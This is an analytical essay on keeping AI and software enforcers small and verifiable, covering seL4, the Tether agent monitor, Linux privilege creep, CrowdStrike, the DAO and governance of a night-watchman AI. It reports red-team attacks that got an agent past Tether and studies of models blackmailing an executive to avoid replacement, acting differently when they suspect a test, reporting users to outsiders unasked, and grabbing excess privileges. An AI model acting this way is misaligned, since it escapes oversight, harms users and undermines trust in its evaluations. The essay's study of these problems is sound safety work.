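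The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) also fixed security faults, all in areas that the proofs didn't cover. For version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, the developers audited the unproved code, including the unproved parts of verified versions. The seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting several of the problems.

During 2026, the verification company Proofcraft completed seL4's confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. It also completed a correctness proof, on the open RISC-V design, for a version of seL4 that controls how much processor time each program gets. According to Heiser, the proofs now run to well over a million lines, but in March 2026 they still covered only machines that use a single processor core. An enforcer that policed thousands of agents would probably need more than one core.

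### Why proofs favour small systems

Heiser reports that the work of verifying a program grows roughly with the square of the size of its specification, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the work. This is a stronger reason to keep an enforcer small than the number of bugs, which grows roughly in proportion to the code.

Much of the work is proving invariants, which are facts that must remain true whatever the program does, such as the total number of coins in the market. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so 5 operations and 4 invariants give 20 things to prove, and doubling both gives 80. The seL4 team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of the proof. Heiser and Elphinstone wrote that even 9,000 lines of code had pushed the limits of what was achievable.

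Dividing a system into independent parts helps. If the work for a specification of size n is n², then splitting it into k equal parts reduces the total to

k × (n/k)² = n²/k

Dividing the kernel into five parts would ideally cut the proof work to a fifth. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the separate specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. A minimal kernel is also hard to divide, since its functions depend heavily on one another.

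The calculation supports moving functions out of the enforcer, even if people still have to trust those functions. Suppose the program that handles refunds for antiques runs outside the market's enforcer. A mistake in the program can still cost a buyer money, but people can verify the program without proving again that it preserves every invariant of the ledger. Most components of LionsOS, the operating system built on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines of code, and early work suggests automatic tools can verify components of this kind.

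### Policy engines for AI agents

A policy engine is about the right size for this kind of proof. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes one for AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The engine is written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, so the same text is both the program and its specification.

Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and then tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether has to allow the first and block the second. It labels every file Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, and when the agent copies a file's contents, it passes on the label too. The report therefore has the inventory's label by the second upload, which the policy prohibits.

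Tether runs a command on a disposable copy of the file system instead of guessing from the command's text what it will do. It monitors the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload". The policy engine checks these actions. If it allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real file system; otherwise, it discards them.

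Sistla and colleagues proved four properties of the policy language. One is that adding a permissive rule never cancels another rule's refusal. Another is that a refused action leaves the engine's record of labels and privileges unchanged, much like the "refused" case in the market's specification. They also proved seven properties of the particular policy they tested, which has 24 rules. Each proof has the form

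∀ā: ¬bad(exec(S₀, ā))

Here ā is any finite sequence of actions, S₀ is the starting state, and exec gives the state after the policy has allowed or refused each action. The formula means that no sequence of actions, however long, leads to a bad state.

One property is that an agent that starts without secret data never gets any. The engine records the highest label of anything the agent has seen. Only reading a file or receiving network data can raise this label, and the policy blocks both when the data is labelled Secret. So if the recorded label is at most Sensitive before an action, it is at most Sensitive afterwards, and therefore after any number of actions.

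These proofs assume that Tether translates commands into abstract actions correctly. Nobody has proved that it does, and testers found the gaps in this translation. Sistla and colleagues told an AI agent to try getting around the monitor, and 40% of its attacks on the first version succeeded. One reason was that Tether didn't follow hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of repairs, no attacks succeeded, but the test used only ten tasks and one attacking model. People also have to trust the operating system, the part that watches commands, and the software that runs Lean programs.

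On two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could model and wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. A monitor based on a language model caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. The comparison favours Tether because it leaves out attacks that Tether can't model, such as malicious changes to code the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 20% to 30% of runs can't be checked without understanding their content. They also refined Tether's policy on runs from the benchmarks, so the policy might do worse on new runs.

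In Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access policies, an action is allowed only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. If the market's policy forbids payments above 100 coins, nobody can get around this by adding more permissions. Amazon's engineers proved this property in Lean, but for a model of Cedar, not for the faster program that customers run. To check that the program matches the model, they run both on millions of random policies and requests and look for differences in the results.

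In *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Disselkoen and colleagues report that the proofs uncovered 4 bugs and random testing another 21. This approach takes less work than a refinement proof and lets engineers write fast code in the usual way, but a difference could remain that no test has hit. Cedar also keeps no memory between requests. To apply Rule 2, it would need another program to report whether the courier had recorded a delivery, and its answer would depend on that report being correct.

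### Bugs in verified systems

The faults in seL4 and Tether fit a pattern that Fonseca and colleagues documented in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay in agreement, such as those holding copies of a database. The researchers examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connected the verified code to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered.

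We can't estimate how common such bugs are from sixteen found in three research systems, and the researchers looked hardest where they expected to find them. But the study supports the case for verification, because the proofs seem to have worked where they applied and the remaining faults were at the edges of what the proofs covered.

One of the specification problems concerned whether a system carries out each request exactly once. The market's table has the same gap. Suppose the buyer asks to pay 40 coins, the reply gets lost, and the buyer's software sends the request again. Both requests meet the condition in the first row, so the enforcer pays 80 coins, and a proof that the code refines the table would still succeed. The usual fix is to number the requests and have the enforcer refuse any number it has already handled.

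The connecting layer could cause a similar loss. If the code that reads incoming messages turns "5.00" into 500, the verified part will work as specified and transfer 500 coins. It therefore makes sense to test message formats, clocks and storage, even though they seem less interesting than the ledger.

In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former US cyber official, warns that a system can remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as its proof requires.

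### Proofs written by AI

Verifying one small kernel took eleven person-years, and the amount of work required has kept verification rare. AI is now reducing that work because language models can write proofs. Nobody has to trust the model, because a small proof checker examines every step, as with the proofs about sellers' pricing programs.

Engineers are already using AI in this way for systems software. Sistla and colleagues had a language model write the proofs about their policy and used Lean to check them. When a proof isn't possible, the model looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a bad state. At the 2026 seL4 summit, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described AI agents that write components for seL4 systems, along with their specifications and tests, and carry out the verification. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, argued there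 that AI is "rapidly lowering the barrier to entry" for formal methods.

If proofs become easy to produce, one argument for a small enforcer gets weaker. People could add functions without worrying that the work of proving them grows with the square of the specification's size. But they would still have to read the specification, and a larger enforcer needs a longer one.

That reading is hard because an enforcer's specification is new, long, and full of choices people disagree about. If an AI writes the specification as well as the proof, it could leave a gap by mistake or on purpose. For example, it might define the "owner" of an account to include the enforcer. The first row of the table would look the same, the checker would accept the proof, and the enforcer could spend everyone's coins. So the definitions need at least as much attention as the rules.

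### Why a learned enforcer is different

All these proofs concern programs that people can specify. A language model that judges whether sellers are deceiving buyers has no such specification. To write one, somebody would have to define deception precisely for every possible conversation, and that definition might make the model unnecessary.

Researchers can prove more limited things about neural networks, the kind of program that language models are. A common example is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For an input x₀ and a small distance ε,

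for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x₀)

where f is the network's answer. One way to prove this is to calculate how far each number inside the network can move. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x − y), where x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1. The value of 2x − y is then between 1 and 4, and so is the output. The calculation continues layer by layer until it reaches the answer.

Simple ranges leave out how quantities are related. If x is between 1 and 2, then x − x is always 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives anything from −1 to 1. Over many layers, such errors can make the final range too wide to be useful. An exact method can handle each unit's on and off cases separately, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the method has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

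In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Later tools can prove robustness for some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but large language models have hundreds of billions or more.

Robustness would also be of limited help to the market. "Solid brass" and "brass all the way through" mean the same thing, but they may be so far apart as inputs that a proof about tiny changes wouldn't cover the rewording. And a judge that accepts a lie can still be robust if it also accepts every similar lie.

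In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny networks, built like language models, that pick the largest number from a short list. Running a network on every possible list would also prove its accuracy, but this quickly takes too much computation as the lists get longer. The researchers shortened their proofs by using what they had learned about how the networks worked, and a better understanding gave tighter bounds.

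This suggests that proofs about larger models would need a good account of their inner workings. Nobody has a complete account for a large language model. A partial one could give evidence that a learned enforcer was staying within its rules, but not a proof.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues offered a way around this problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach combines a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The network could propose an action or a plan, and the system would carry it out only if it passed the check, so people wouldn't have to explain the whole network.

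The guarantee can be a limit on probability. Suppose the world model includes the assumption that couriers falsify at most one delivery record in 1,000. The verifier might then prove that the chance of a buyer paying for a missing parcel is at most 0.1% per order. If the couriers later collude to falsify more records than this, the proof is still valid, but its conclusion no longer applies to the market.

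The world model is easy for Rule 1, because the enforcer's ledger determines who owns which coins, but it may be the hardest part for other rules. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, are too complex to model and measure in enough detail to support strong guarantees.

A cautious world model is one possible reply. It can include everything that could happen instead of predicting exactly what will. Tether does this on a small scale. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats information as having passed between them, whether or not it did. This causes some false alarms. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 17 involved commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opened secret files without necessarily using their contents.

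In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on these ideas, with Dalrymple as director. Since then, AI-written proofs have made the verifier look more practical, but progress on world models seems harder to show. Tether can be cautious without interfering too much with harmless work, because a computer offers programs a limited set of operations and most harmless work doesn't look like theft.

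A night watchman would have no such advantage. Forethought wants it to stop anyone from destroying the universe, but to prove that it would, people would need a model of physics that included every way of destroying the universe. To be cautious, they could build the model to count every unfamiliar high-energy experiment as a threat, but the watchman would then have to stop a good deal of ordinary physics research.

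## Why limited enforcers acquire new powers

A proof covers only the enforcer that people specified, and they can specify a more powerful one next year. The market's founders might add a way to freeze suspicious accounts, then access to sellers' messages, then a power to close shops that refuse to share them. Each step could look sensible at the time. This growth of functions or powers beyond those first given is called scope creep. It has happened in operating systems for decades, and some of it is easy to measure.

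### Linux, one driver at a time

The Linux kernel is about 4,200 times as large as it was in 1991. Williams (2001) counted every line in the early releases, including documentation, in *2.0.39 kernel release history*. Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* gives the figures for 2015 and 2025, and sk's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* gives the latest.

| Date | Version | Lines |
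|---|---|---|
| September 1991 | 0.01 | 10,239 |
| March 1994 | 1.0 | 176,250 |
| June 1996 | 2.0 | 777,956 |
| Mid-2015 | | 20 million |
| January 2025 | | 40 million |
| June 2026 | 7.2 (test version) | 43.2 million |

The last figure depends on the counting tool. Four tools gave between 40.4 and 43.2 million lines for the same version. The counts differ mostly because one tool skips a type of file that describes hardware.

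Nobody planned a kernel of 43 million lines. More than half of the code is drivers, which operate particular pieces of hardware, and each one was useful to the people who owned that hardware. The driver for AMD's graphics processors alone has about 6.35 million lines, over 600 times as many as the whole seL4 microkernel. As sk points out, much of this code loads only on machines with the matching hardware, so no computer runs all of it. But any driver that loads into the kernel runs with the kernel's full privilege.

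Linux developers also delete old code. With version 7.1 they began to drop support for Intel's i486 processors and removed more than 140,000 lines of obsolete code. The kernel still grew by about 570,000 lines between that version and the first test version of 7.2. AI may now be speeding up the additions. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports a record 19,671 sets of changes since the previous version.

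### The privilege that became "the new root"

Lines of code are only a rough measure of a program's power, since a line that lets it do anything is as short as one that lets it read the clock. The Linux privilege CAP_SYS_ADMIN is a clearer example of a permission whose scope grew.

On Linux, the user called root can do almost anything. Version 2.2 divided root's power into separate privileges, so that a program could have only the ones it needed. (Linux calls them "capabilities", but unlike the courier's token they don't name a particular resource.) One privilege lets a program set the system clock, and another lets it send signals to any other program. By version 3.2 there were 36 of these privileges.

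Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, found that 451 of the 1,167 privilege checks in the Linux 3.2 code were for CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Kerrisk called it "the new root" because a hostile program that holds it has several ways to gain all the other privileges. Programs are also more likely to receive this privilege than any other, because so many operations require it.

In Kerrisk's explanation, a developer who has written a new feature has to choose which privilege it should require. Creating a new privilege is unattractive because administrators would struggle to manage hundreds of them. There is little guidance on the existing privileges, and nobody was in charge of assigning them. The developer knows that system administrators will use the feature, so they choose CAP_SYS_ADMIN because its name seems to fit.

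The figures partly support this account. CAP_SYS_ADMIN's share of the checks rose from 16% in Linux 2.2 to 30% in 3.2 when drivers and code for processors outside the Intel-compatible family are excluded. The trend is less clear for the whole kernel, where the share was 42% in version 2.2, 39% in 3.2 and, as Kerrisk reported in 2019 in LWN's *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN"*, just over 45% in 5.2. So the privilege seems to have been too broad from the beginning, and it kept gaining new uses as the kernel grew.

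Some developers defended the catch-all privilege, CAP_SYS_ADMIN. One wrote that they had always looked through the other privileges before adding a protected operation, and had almost never found a better fit. Another preferred to put new powers in CAP_SYS_ADMIN because everyone already knew it was dangerous. Adding them to a narrower privilege would give programs that already held it powers their owners never meant to grant. This is a good argument, and it applies to any enforcer with a fixed set of permissions, because adding a function means either widening an existing permission or creating a new one.

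Splitting a broad permission later is slow. Linux 5.8 introduced a separate privilege for performance monitoring. The Linux man-pages' *capabilities* explains that this was done to move the function out of the "overloaded" CAP_SYS_ADMIN. But older programs would stop working if CAP_SYS_ADMIN lost its old powers, so Kerrisk proposed that the kernel accept either the new privilege or the old one after such a split. New programs can then run with fewer privileges, while every program that already has CAP_SYS_ADMIN keeps all of it.

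### Moving Windows graphics into the kernel

Through version 3.51, Windows NT drew its windows and graphics in a separate program outside the kernel. In version 4.0, released in 1996, Microsoft moved this code into the kernel to make it faster. *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper* reports that on a 100-megahertz Pentium, switching to the separate program took 60 to 70 microseconds, while a call into the kernel took 4 or 5. It also says that PowerPoint would display information 15–20% faster, and that a pinball game that had been virtually unplayable would run as well as it did on Windows 95.

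Microsoft expected the whole system to be no faster than before, because a more elaborate desktop would use up much of the gain. The graphics code became a permanent part of the kernel for the sake of speed that other features soon consumed.

The delay may not have been an unavoidable result of keeping graphics outside the kernel, either. Heiser and Elphinstone report that by 1997 L4 could pass a message between separate programs in 0.75 microseconds on a 160-megahertz Pentium. The comparison isn't exact, since Windows also had to manage shared memory and paired threads for each graphics call, but the gap is large enough to support Liedtke's view that speed doesn't justify putting something in the kernel.

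Microsoft conceded that faults in the graphics code could now disrupt the whole system, but said users would hardly notice the difference because Windows NT 3.51 already shut down if its graphics program failed. That is a fair answer about crashes, but it doesn't cover an attacker who takes over the graphics code and can then write to any program's memory because the code runs in the kernel. Microsoft also used earlier exceptions to justify the new one, arguing that the design was not "fundamentally risky" because network and disk drivers had always run in the kernel.

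### CrowdStrike and the slow way out

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's Falcon security software caused millions of Windows computers to crash. Falcon monitors a computer for signs of attack, and part of it runs in the kernel. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) traces the crashes to a routine content update.

According to The Hacker News (2024), CrowdStrike had added a new type of detection rule to catch attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Rules of this type had 21 inputs, but the part of Falcon that applied them received only 20. When an update contained a rule that used the 21st, Falcon tried to read memory beyond the end of its list. In an ordinary program, this mistake would have crashed only that program. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root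 Cause Analysis* (2024).

The update contained data, not new program code. An enforcer whose code had been proved correct and never changed could still have the same weakness, because its behaviour also depends on the rules it loads.

Security companies had put their software in the kernel because they needed to see what other programs were doing and block attacks, and Windows allowed some of this only in the kernel. Microsoft met with the companies in September 2024 to discuss alternatives. Redmond Channel Partner (2025) reported that a private preview of a new platform would start in July 2025, and Microsoft's *What's next* announced its general release for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, 28 months after the crash.

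The Windows platform notifies security products of activity such as new processes and file changes, and lets them block it, while the products run outside the kernel. This separates mechanism from policy, because Windows provides the means of blocking and each company decides what to block.

Few customers have moved yet. Bitdefender and Sophos planned their first products for the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike planned its own for early 2027. Microsoft's Defender was due to be only in preview by then. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, so it apparently intends to keep some code in the kernel. Taking privilege back has been much slower than granting it, even after such a public failure and with the vendors cooperating.

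### How the L4 kernels stayed small

L4 shows that growth isn't inevitable. The original kernel had 6,400 lines of code, and seL4, about twenty years later, had 10,200. Heiser and Elphinstone's figures for the versions in between are less tidy. Pistachio had 23,000 lines. Engineers then cut it down for small devices, and the result, L4-embedded, had 9,000. Its commercial successor grew back to 15,000. (These numbers also depend on the processor and the programming language, so small differences mean little.)

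The largest version was Fiasco.OC, with 37,600 lines. It had also been developed continuously for the longest, and had often supported several generations of L4's interface at once. By contrast, the seL4 team started from scratch because proving an older kernel correct seemed infeasible. This suggests that L4 stayed small partly because people kept replacing it, so they didn't have to keep every old feature.

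The work of proving each extra function correct also limited how many were added. Linux developers have no comparable reason to reject a working driver.

L4's users still needed file systems, drivers and network software. Most of them got these by running a whole copy of Linux in a virtual machine on top of the microkernel. Such a machine still contained a lot of code, but the Linux part no longer ran with full privilege. This suggests that demand for more services doesn't have to enlarge an enforcer if there is an easy place to put the services outside it.

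### How a narrow aim can lead to wide action

In all these cases, people added the powers. An enforcer run by a capable AI could also have its own reasons to expand its powers.

Suppose the founders replace the page of code for Rule 1 (no spending of others' money) with an AI, and tell it to make violations as unlikely as possible. Unlike the old code, the AI can look for anything that lowers the chance of theft. If it could read the sellers' private messages, it might discover a plot early. With more computers, it could check more requests and keep spare copies of the ledger. Preventing anyone from building a rival system that might later alter the ledger would also make theft less likely.

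More formally, the AI chooses the plan *a* that minimises

P(violation | *a*)

Suppose an AI's only objective is to minimize the chance of theft in a market. If closing half of the market's accounts reduces that chance from 0.0010% to 0.0009%, the AI should close them under this objective, because lost trade has no weight in it. The AI also never finishes, since some risk always remains. The objective concerns only one kind of event, but almost anything in the world could affect how likely that event is.

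This is a special case of instrumental convergence, Nick Bostrom's idea that agents with very different goals would have reasons to take similar intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and preventing interference. It may explain why the ban on rivals is so hard to remove from the night-watchman proposals. Dalrymple's objective has the same difficulty, since his watchman would almost always have more violations to prevent.

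The argument applies only to an AI enforcer that actually minimises the probability, notices these options and can carry them out. Designers can try to remove each of these conditions.

**Bounded tasks.** The founders could ask the enforcer to keep the chance of theft below a limit, such as 1% a day, instead of minimizing it. If each trade has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in theft and the market handles 1,000 trades a day, the daily chance is about 0.1%, and the enforcer needs to do nothing more. But if the market grows to 100,000 trades a day, the chance rises to about 9.5%, and the enforcer has to make each trade roughly ten times as safe. With a limit per trade, market growth alone would not require the enforcer to do this.

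A limit still doesn't specify how the enforcer should meet it. If the chance of theft must stay below 1%, the enforcer could close the market, which would reduce the chance to zero. If the enforcer must also be very confident that it has met the limit, it always has a reason to collect more information.

Limiting the actions available to an enforcer seems the most dependable way to stop it from acquiring new powers. In the market's payment system, the enforcer can only make requests listed in a table, which let it move, lock and release coins under fixed conditions. It couldn't read messages or buy computers even if it wanted to. But this protection holds only while every permitted request is harmless in all circumstances. If the founders add a power to freeze any account "to prevent theft", the enforcer could use it against a founder who planned to replace it.

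A reference monitor acts only when a program requests access. The market's enforcer could likewise act only on request or when a deadline passes, so it would have no reason to search for violations. Forethought's watchmen would enforce only those contracts whose parties had asked for enforcement. But some victims can't ask. A person may not know they have been robbed, and nobody can file a complaint about an engineered disease until it has begun to spread. Agents can also abuse the right to ask, for example by sending a thousand complaints about a competitor.

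Together, these limits answer the argument quite well for Rules 1 to 3, where the enforcer needs only a few powers and can wait for someone to use it. They help a night watchman much less, because it has to act before an attack, often without a complaint, and against weapons nobody has thought of yet. A short list of permitted actions might therefore leave it unable to do its job.

### AI models that exceed their instructions

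Today's language models don't minimise a formula like the one above, so their behaviour is a separate question. Several tests suggest that they can go beyond a task without having any large goal. PocketOS's coding agent used a powerful token because it had found one while fixing something else, and many agents in the 544-scenario test often picked tools with more privilege than they needed.

An enforcer's designers should worry more about a model that starts policing without being asked. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model came across serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had suitable tools and was told to take initiative or act boldly, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press and the police, even though nobody had asked it to report anything.

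Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues studied this behaviour across models in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). They staged cases of misconduct and recorded whether an agent told outsiders without its user's knowledge. The rates varied widely between model families. Instructions that encouraged the agent to act morally raised the rates substantially. A more complex task lowered them, as did more tools and a detailed procedure to follow.

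These results suggest that a general appeal to justice in an enforcer's instructions may produce initiative that a limited enforcer is supposed to lack, while a specific procedure for suspicious cases could reduce it. An AI that reports a serious crime, as some people will think it should, may be wrong about the crime. The language model that searched Emergence World's logs for deception sometimes made mistakes of this kind.

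In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models as email assistants at fictional companies. In one scenario, the assistant learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero.

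The scenario left the assistant few other ways to avoid replacement, so these percentages don't predict how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The models are also well over a year old. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated it was in a real deployment, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated it was being tested. A low rate in a test may therefore be poor evidence of how a model that recognises tests will behave in deployment.

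In each of these experiments, the model was able to do things it shouldn't have done, and instructions changed only how often it did them. This is a good reason to restrict what an enforcer can do rather than rely on telling it to stay within its role.

### Keeping an enforcer from growing

The simplest protection is a fixed interface, a short list of requests that the enforcer accepts and never extends. This would stop people from adding a request to freeze accounts, for example, but not from changing the code behind existing requests. In Windows NT 4.0, Microsoft moved the code for graphics functions into the kernel, while emphasising that programs would call those functions exactly as before. CrowdStrike's failure also required no new kind of request. A fixed interface therefore also needs a fixed specification of what each request does, and checks on the data that the enforcer loads.

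Grants of power can also expire. If the founders let the enforcer freeze accounts during a wave of fraud, the power could end after 30 days unless they renewed it. CAP_SYS_ADMIN suggests why this could help. Each new use of it stayed unless somebody did the work of removing it, which risked breaking programs that had come to depend on it, whereas a power with an expiry date ends by default. Expiring permissions have worked in tests on AI agents that carry out tasks, such as the coding agents with single-use authorisations, but those tests didn't involve an enforcer's own powers, so the evidence is indirect. The founders might also renew every grant without reviewing it.

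A size budget has better historical support. The effort of verification kept seL4 at around 10,000 lines, and the limits of small devices brought L4-embedded down to 9,000. Neither case is an experiment, since both teams already wanted a small kernel, but both kernels are far smaller than Linux. However, a budget for code doesn't limit the enforcer's power. The power to close any account might take ten lines to implement, while a careful refund procedure might take a thousand. A budget for the specification, or for the number of things the enforcer can do to an agent, would be closer to what the founders care about. AI-written proofs make such an explicit budget more important, because verification may soon take too little effort to discourage anyone from expanding the enforcer.

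The founders could also require people to justify every function again at regular intervals, starting from an empty list and applying Liedtke's test to each item. The best evidence for this is the history of L4, whose designers rewrote the kernel repeatedly and dropped clans and chiefs, message time limits and other features that had once seemed useful. Rewriting is practical for 10,000 lines of code but not for 43 million, so this protection works best if the reviews start while the enforcer is still small.

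Review seems to achieve less when reviewers have no power to refuse. Kerrisk proposed clearer guidelines, regular statistics and a check of new privilege uses in each Linux release. One inappropriate use of CAP_SYS_ADMIN was stopped while he was preparing the 2012 article, but seven years later the privilege's share of all checks had risen. Central control may not be enough either. A commenter on Kerrisk's article had seen similar overlaps and odd divisions in the 1980s among the privileges of the VMS operating system, whose makers presumably managed its design centrally.

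## Who can change, repair or stop the enforcer

Expiry dates, size limits and reviews restrain only people who can't remove them. If the market's founders can replace the enforcer's code whenever they like, they can delete the 30-day limit on freezing accounts or add a line that sends them everyone's coins. So anyone who can change the rules or the code is part of the trusted computing base, however small the enforcer is.

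### Amending, repairing and stopping

Control over an enforcer includes at least three powers, which different people can hold. Amending changes the specification, for instance by adding a fee to every payment. Repairing changes the code so that it meets the existing specification. Shutting down stops the enforcer without changing the specification or the code.

Without further checks, the power to repair is as dangerous as the power to amend, because a thief can install anything and call it a repair. Formal verification can separate the two powers. The market's computer could reject any repair without a machine-checked proof that the new code refines the old specification. A dishonest repairer could then add a way to spend other people's coins only through something the proof doesn't cover, such as the code that starts the machine.

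Some changes are hard to classify as either repairs or amendments. An early version of the market's specification let an owner gain 10 coins by paying themselves. Fixing this changes the specification, so it is technically an amendment, though nearly everyone would call it a repair.

### The DAO

In 2016, people had this disagreement over 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. Ether is the currency of Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared ledger and run programs on it. The DAO, one of those programs, was an investment fund holding about $150 million. Under the fund's terms, its code overrode any description of it, and nobody could edit the code once it was running.

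Members of the DAO could leave and take their share. Its program sent the money before reducing the member's balance, so an attacker wrote a program that responded to each payment by immediately requesting another. Because the balance still showed the full share, the DAO kept paying.

The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks, so the community had time to debate reversing the theft. Supporters said that the members had clearly never agreed to give their money away, and that the code was only a means of carrying out what they had agreed. They also didn't want a thief to own more than 4% of all ether. Opponents replied that the code was the agreement, and that people used Ethereum because nobody could reverse a transaction. They also warned that if the community rescued one popular fund, governments and other victims would ask for reversals too.

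In July, most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers installed new software that moved the fund's ether into a refund program. In an earlier informal vote, weighted by holdings, about 87% had been in favour, but the holders who voted had only about 5% of all ether. Some opponents kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, which did not reverse the theft.

In effect, the two sides disagreed about whether the reversal was a repair or an amendment. It seems defensible as a response to an obvious theft, but it also confirmed the opponents' factual point that the rules had been unalterable only for people acting through the DAO. Anyone who could get enough computers to run different software had been in the TCB from the start.

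The people who lost that argument could leave and keep their own ledger, but people who objected to a change in a night watchman's rules would have no such option, because two watchmen with different rules can't both control the same planet.

### What a change does to a proof

A proof applies to one exact program and one exact specification. If someone changes a line of the program, the proof still holds for the old version but does not cover the new one.

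Suppose an enforcer has 5 operations and 4 invariants, and the founders add an operation that freezes accounts. The new operation has to preserve the 4 old invariants, and all 6 operations have to preserve a new invariant, that a frozen account never loses coins. That makes 10 new proofs. Freezing may also conflict with an old promise, since an order can't end in a refund to an account that accepts no coins.

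The seL4 developers maintain the proofs together with the code. Automatic tests show whether a proposed change affects code that the proofs cover. If it does, the developers must update the proofs before they can call the new version verified. In 2009, the seL4 team reported that updating the proofs after small, local changes took little work. A new call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. Features that interacted with many parts of the kernel took much longer.

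Even a few days is too long to wait if a thief is emptying accounts. The power to stop the enforcer therefore also helps with repairs, by giving people time to prove that the repair is right.

### Terms in the night-watchman proposals

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman proposes letting a consensus of the world's major powers amend the watchman's duties or retire it. The watchman would prevent every other attempt to shut it down or change its aims. Neyman wouldn't name the United States and China in the conditions, since either might be unimportant in a hundred years. Someone would therefore have to decide which countries count as major powers, and that person or body would also be part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

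Whoever interprets the rules could change their effect without amending them. Neyman suggests either a panel that works like a court or instructions for the watchman to simulate a panel and follow its likely verdict. The second option is more worrying, because the watchman would be interpreting its own rules.

Forethought, whose nightwatchmen would accept policy updates by vote, warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to update could shut off moral and social progress (lock-in). If the code is too easy to update, rogue actors could rewrite it (capture). Distance makes lock-in worse. A message takes about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so a colony there would live with an old rule or bug for at least that long.

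Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star system and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. No colony could then destroy its neighbours, though Forethought accepts that people inside a galaxy would lose their protection against astronomical suffering.

Neither proposal sets out a separate procedure for repairs. Neyman's watchman is supposed to improve itself, so it would presumably carry out its own.

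Retiring a watchman by agreement may also be harder than it sounds. A commenter on Neyman's post raised the problem that a ban on war changes what each side gets if talks fail, and this applies to talks about retiring the watchman too. Suppose two countries, A and B, could share 120 units of wealth by retiring the watchman, and that they split any gain from agreement equally. If failed talks meant war, which would leave A with 20 and B with 40, agreement would gain them 60 in total, and they would end up with 50 and 70. If failed talks meant that the watchman stayed and protected present property, which would leave A with 70 and B with 30, agreement would gain them only 20, and they would end up with 80 and 40, a shift of 30 units from B to A even though the watchman favors neither country.

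The commenter added that B might foresee this and refuse to accept the watchman. The founders would then have to start by settling hard questions about who gets what, although postponing those questions was one of the proposal's main attractions.

### Five key holders

The trade-off between lock-in and capture is easier to see with numbers. Suppose five people each hold a key, and the market's computer accepts a change only if enough of them sign it. Each holder is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If three signatures are enough, corrupt holders can capture the enforcer when at least three of the five are corrupt:

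10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9%. If all five have to sign, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

Now suppose instead that the holders are all honest, but each is unavailable with probability 0.1 when the enforcer needs a repair. The three-key rule blocks the repair if at least three are missing, again about 0.9% of the time. The five-key rule blocks it if anyone is missing:

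1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

| Signatures needed | Chance that corrupt holders can act alone | Chance that missing holders block a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

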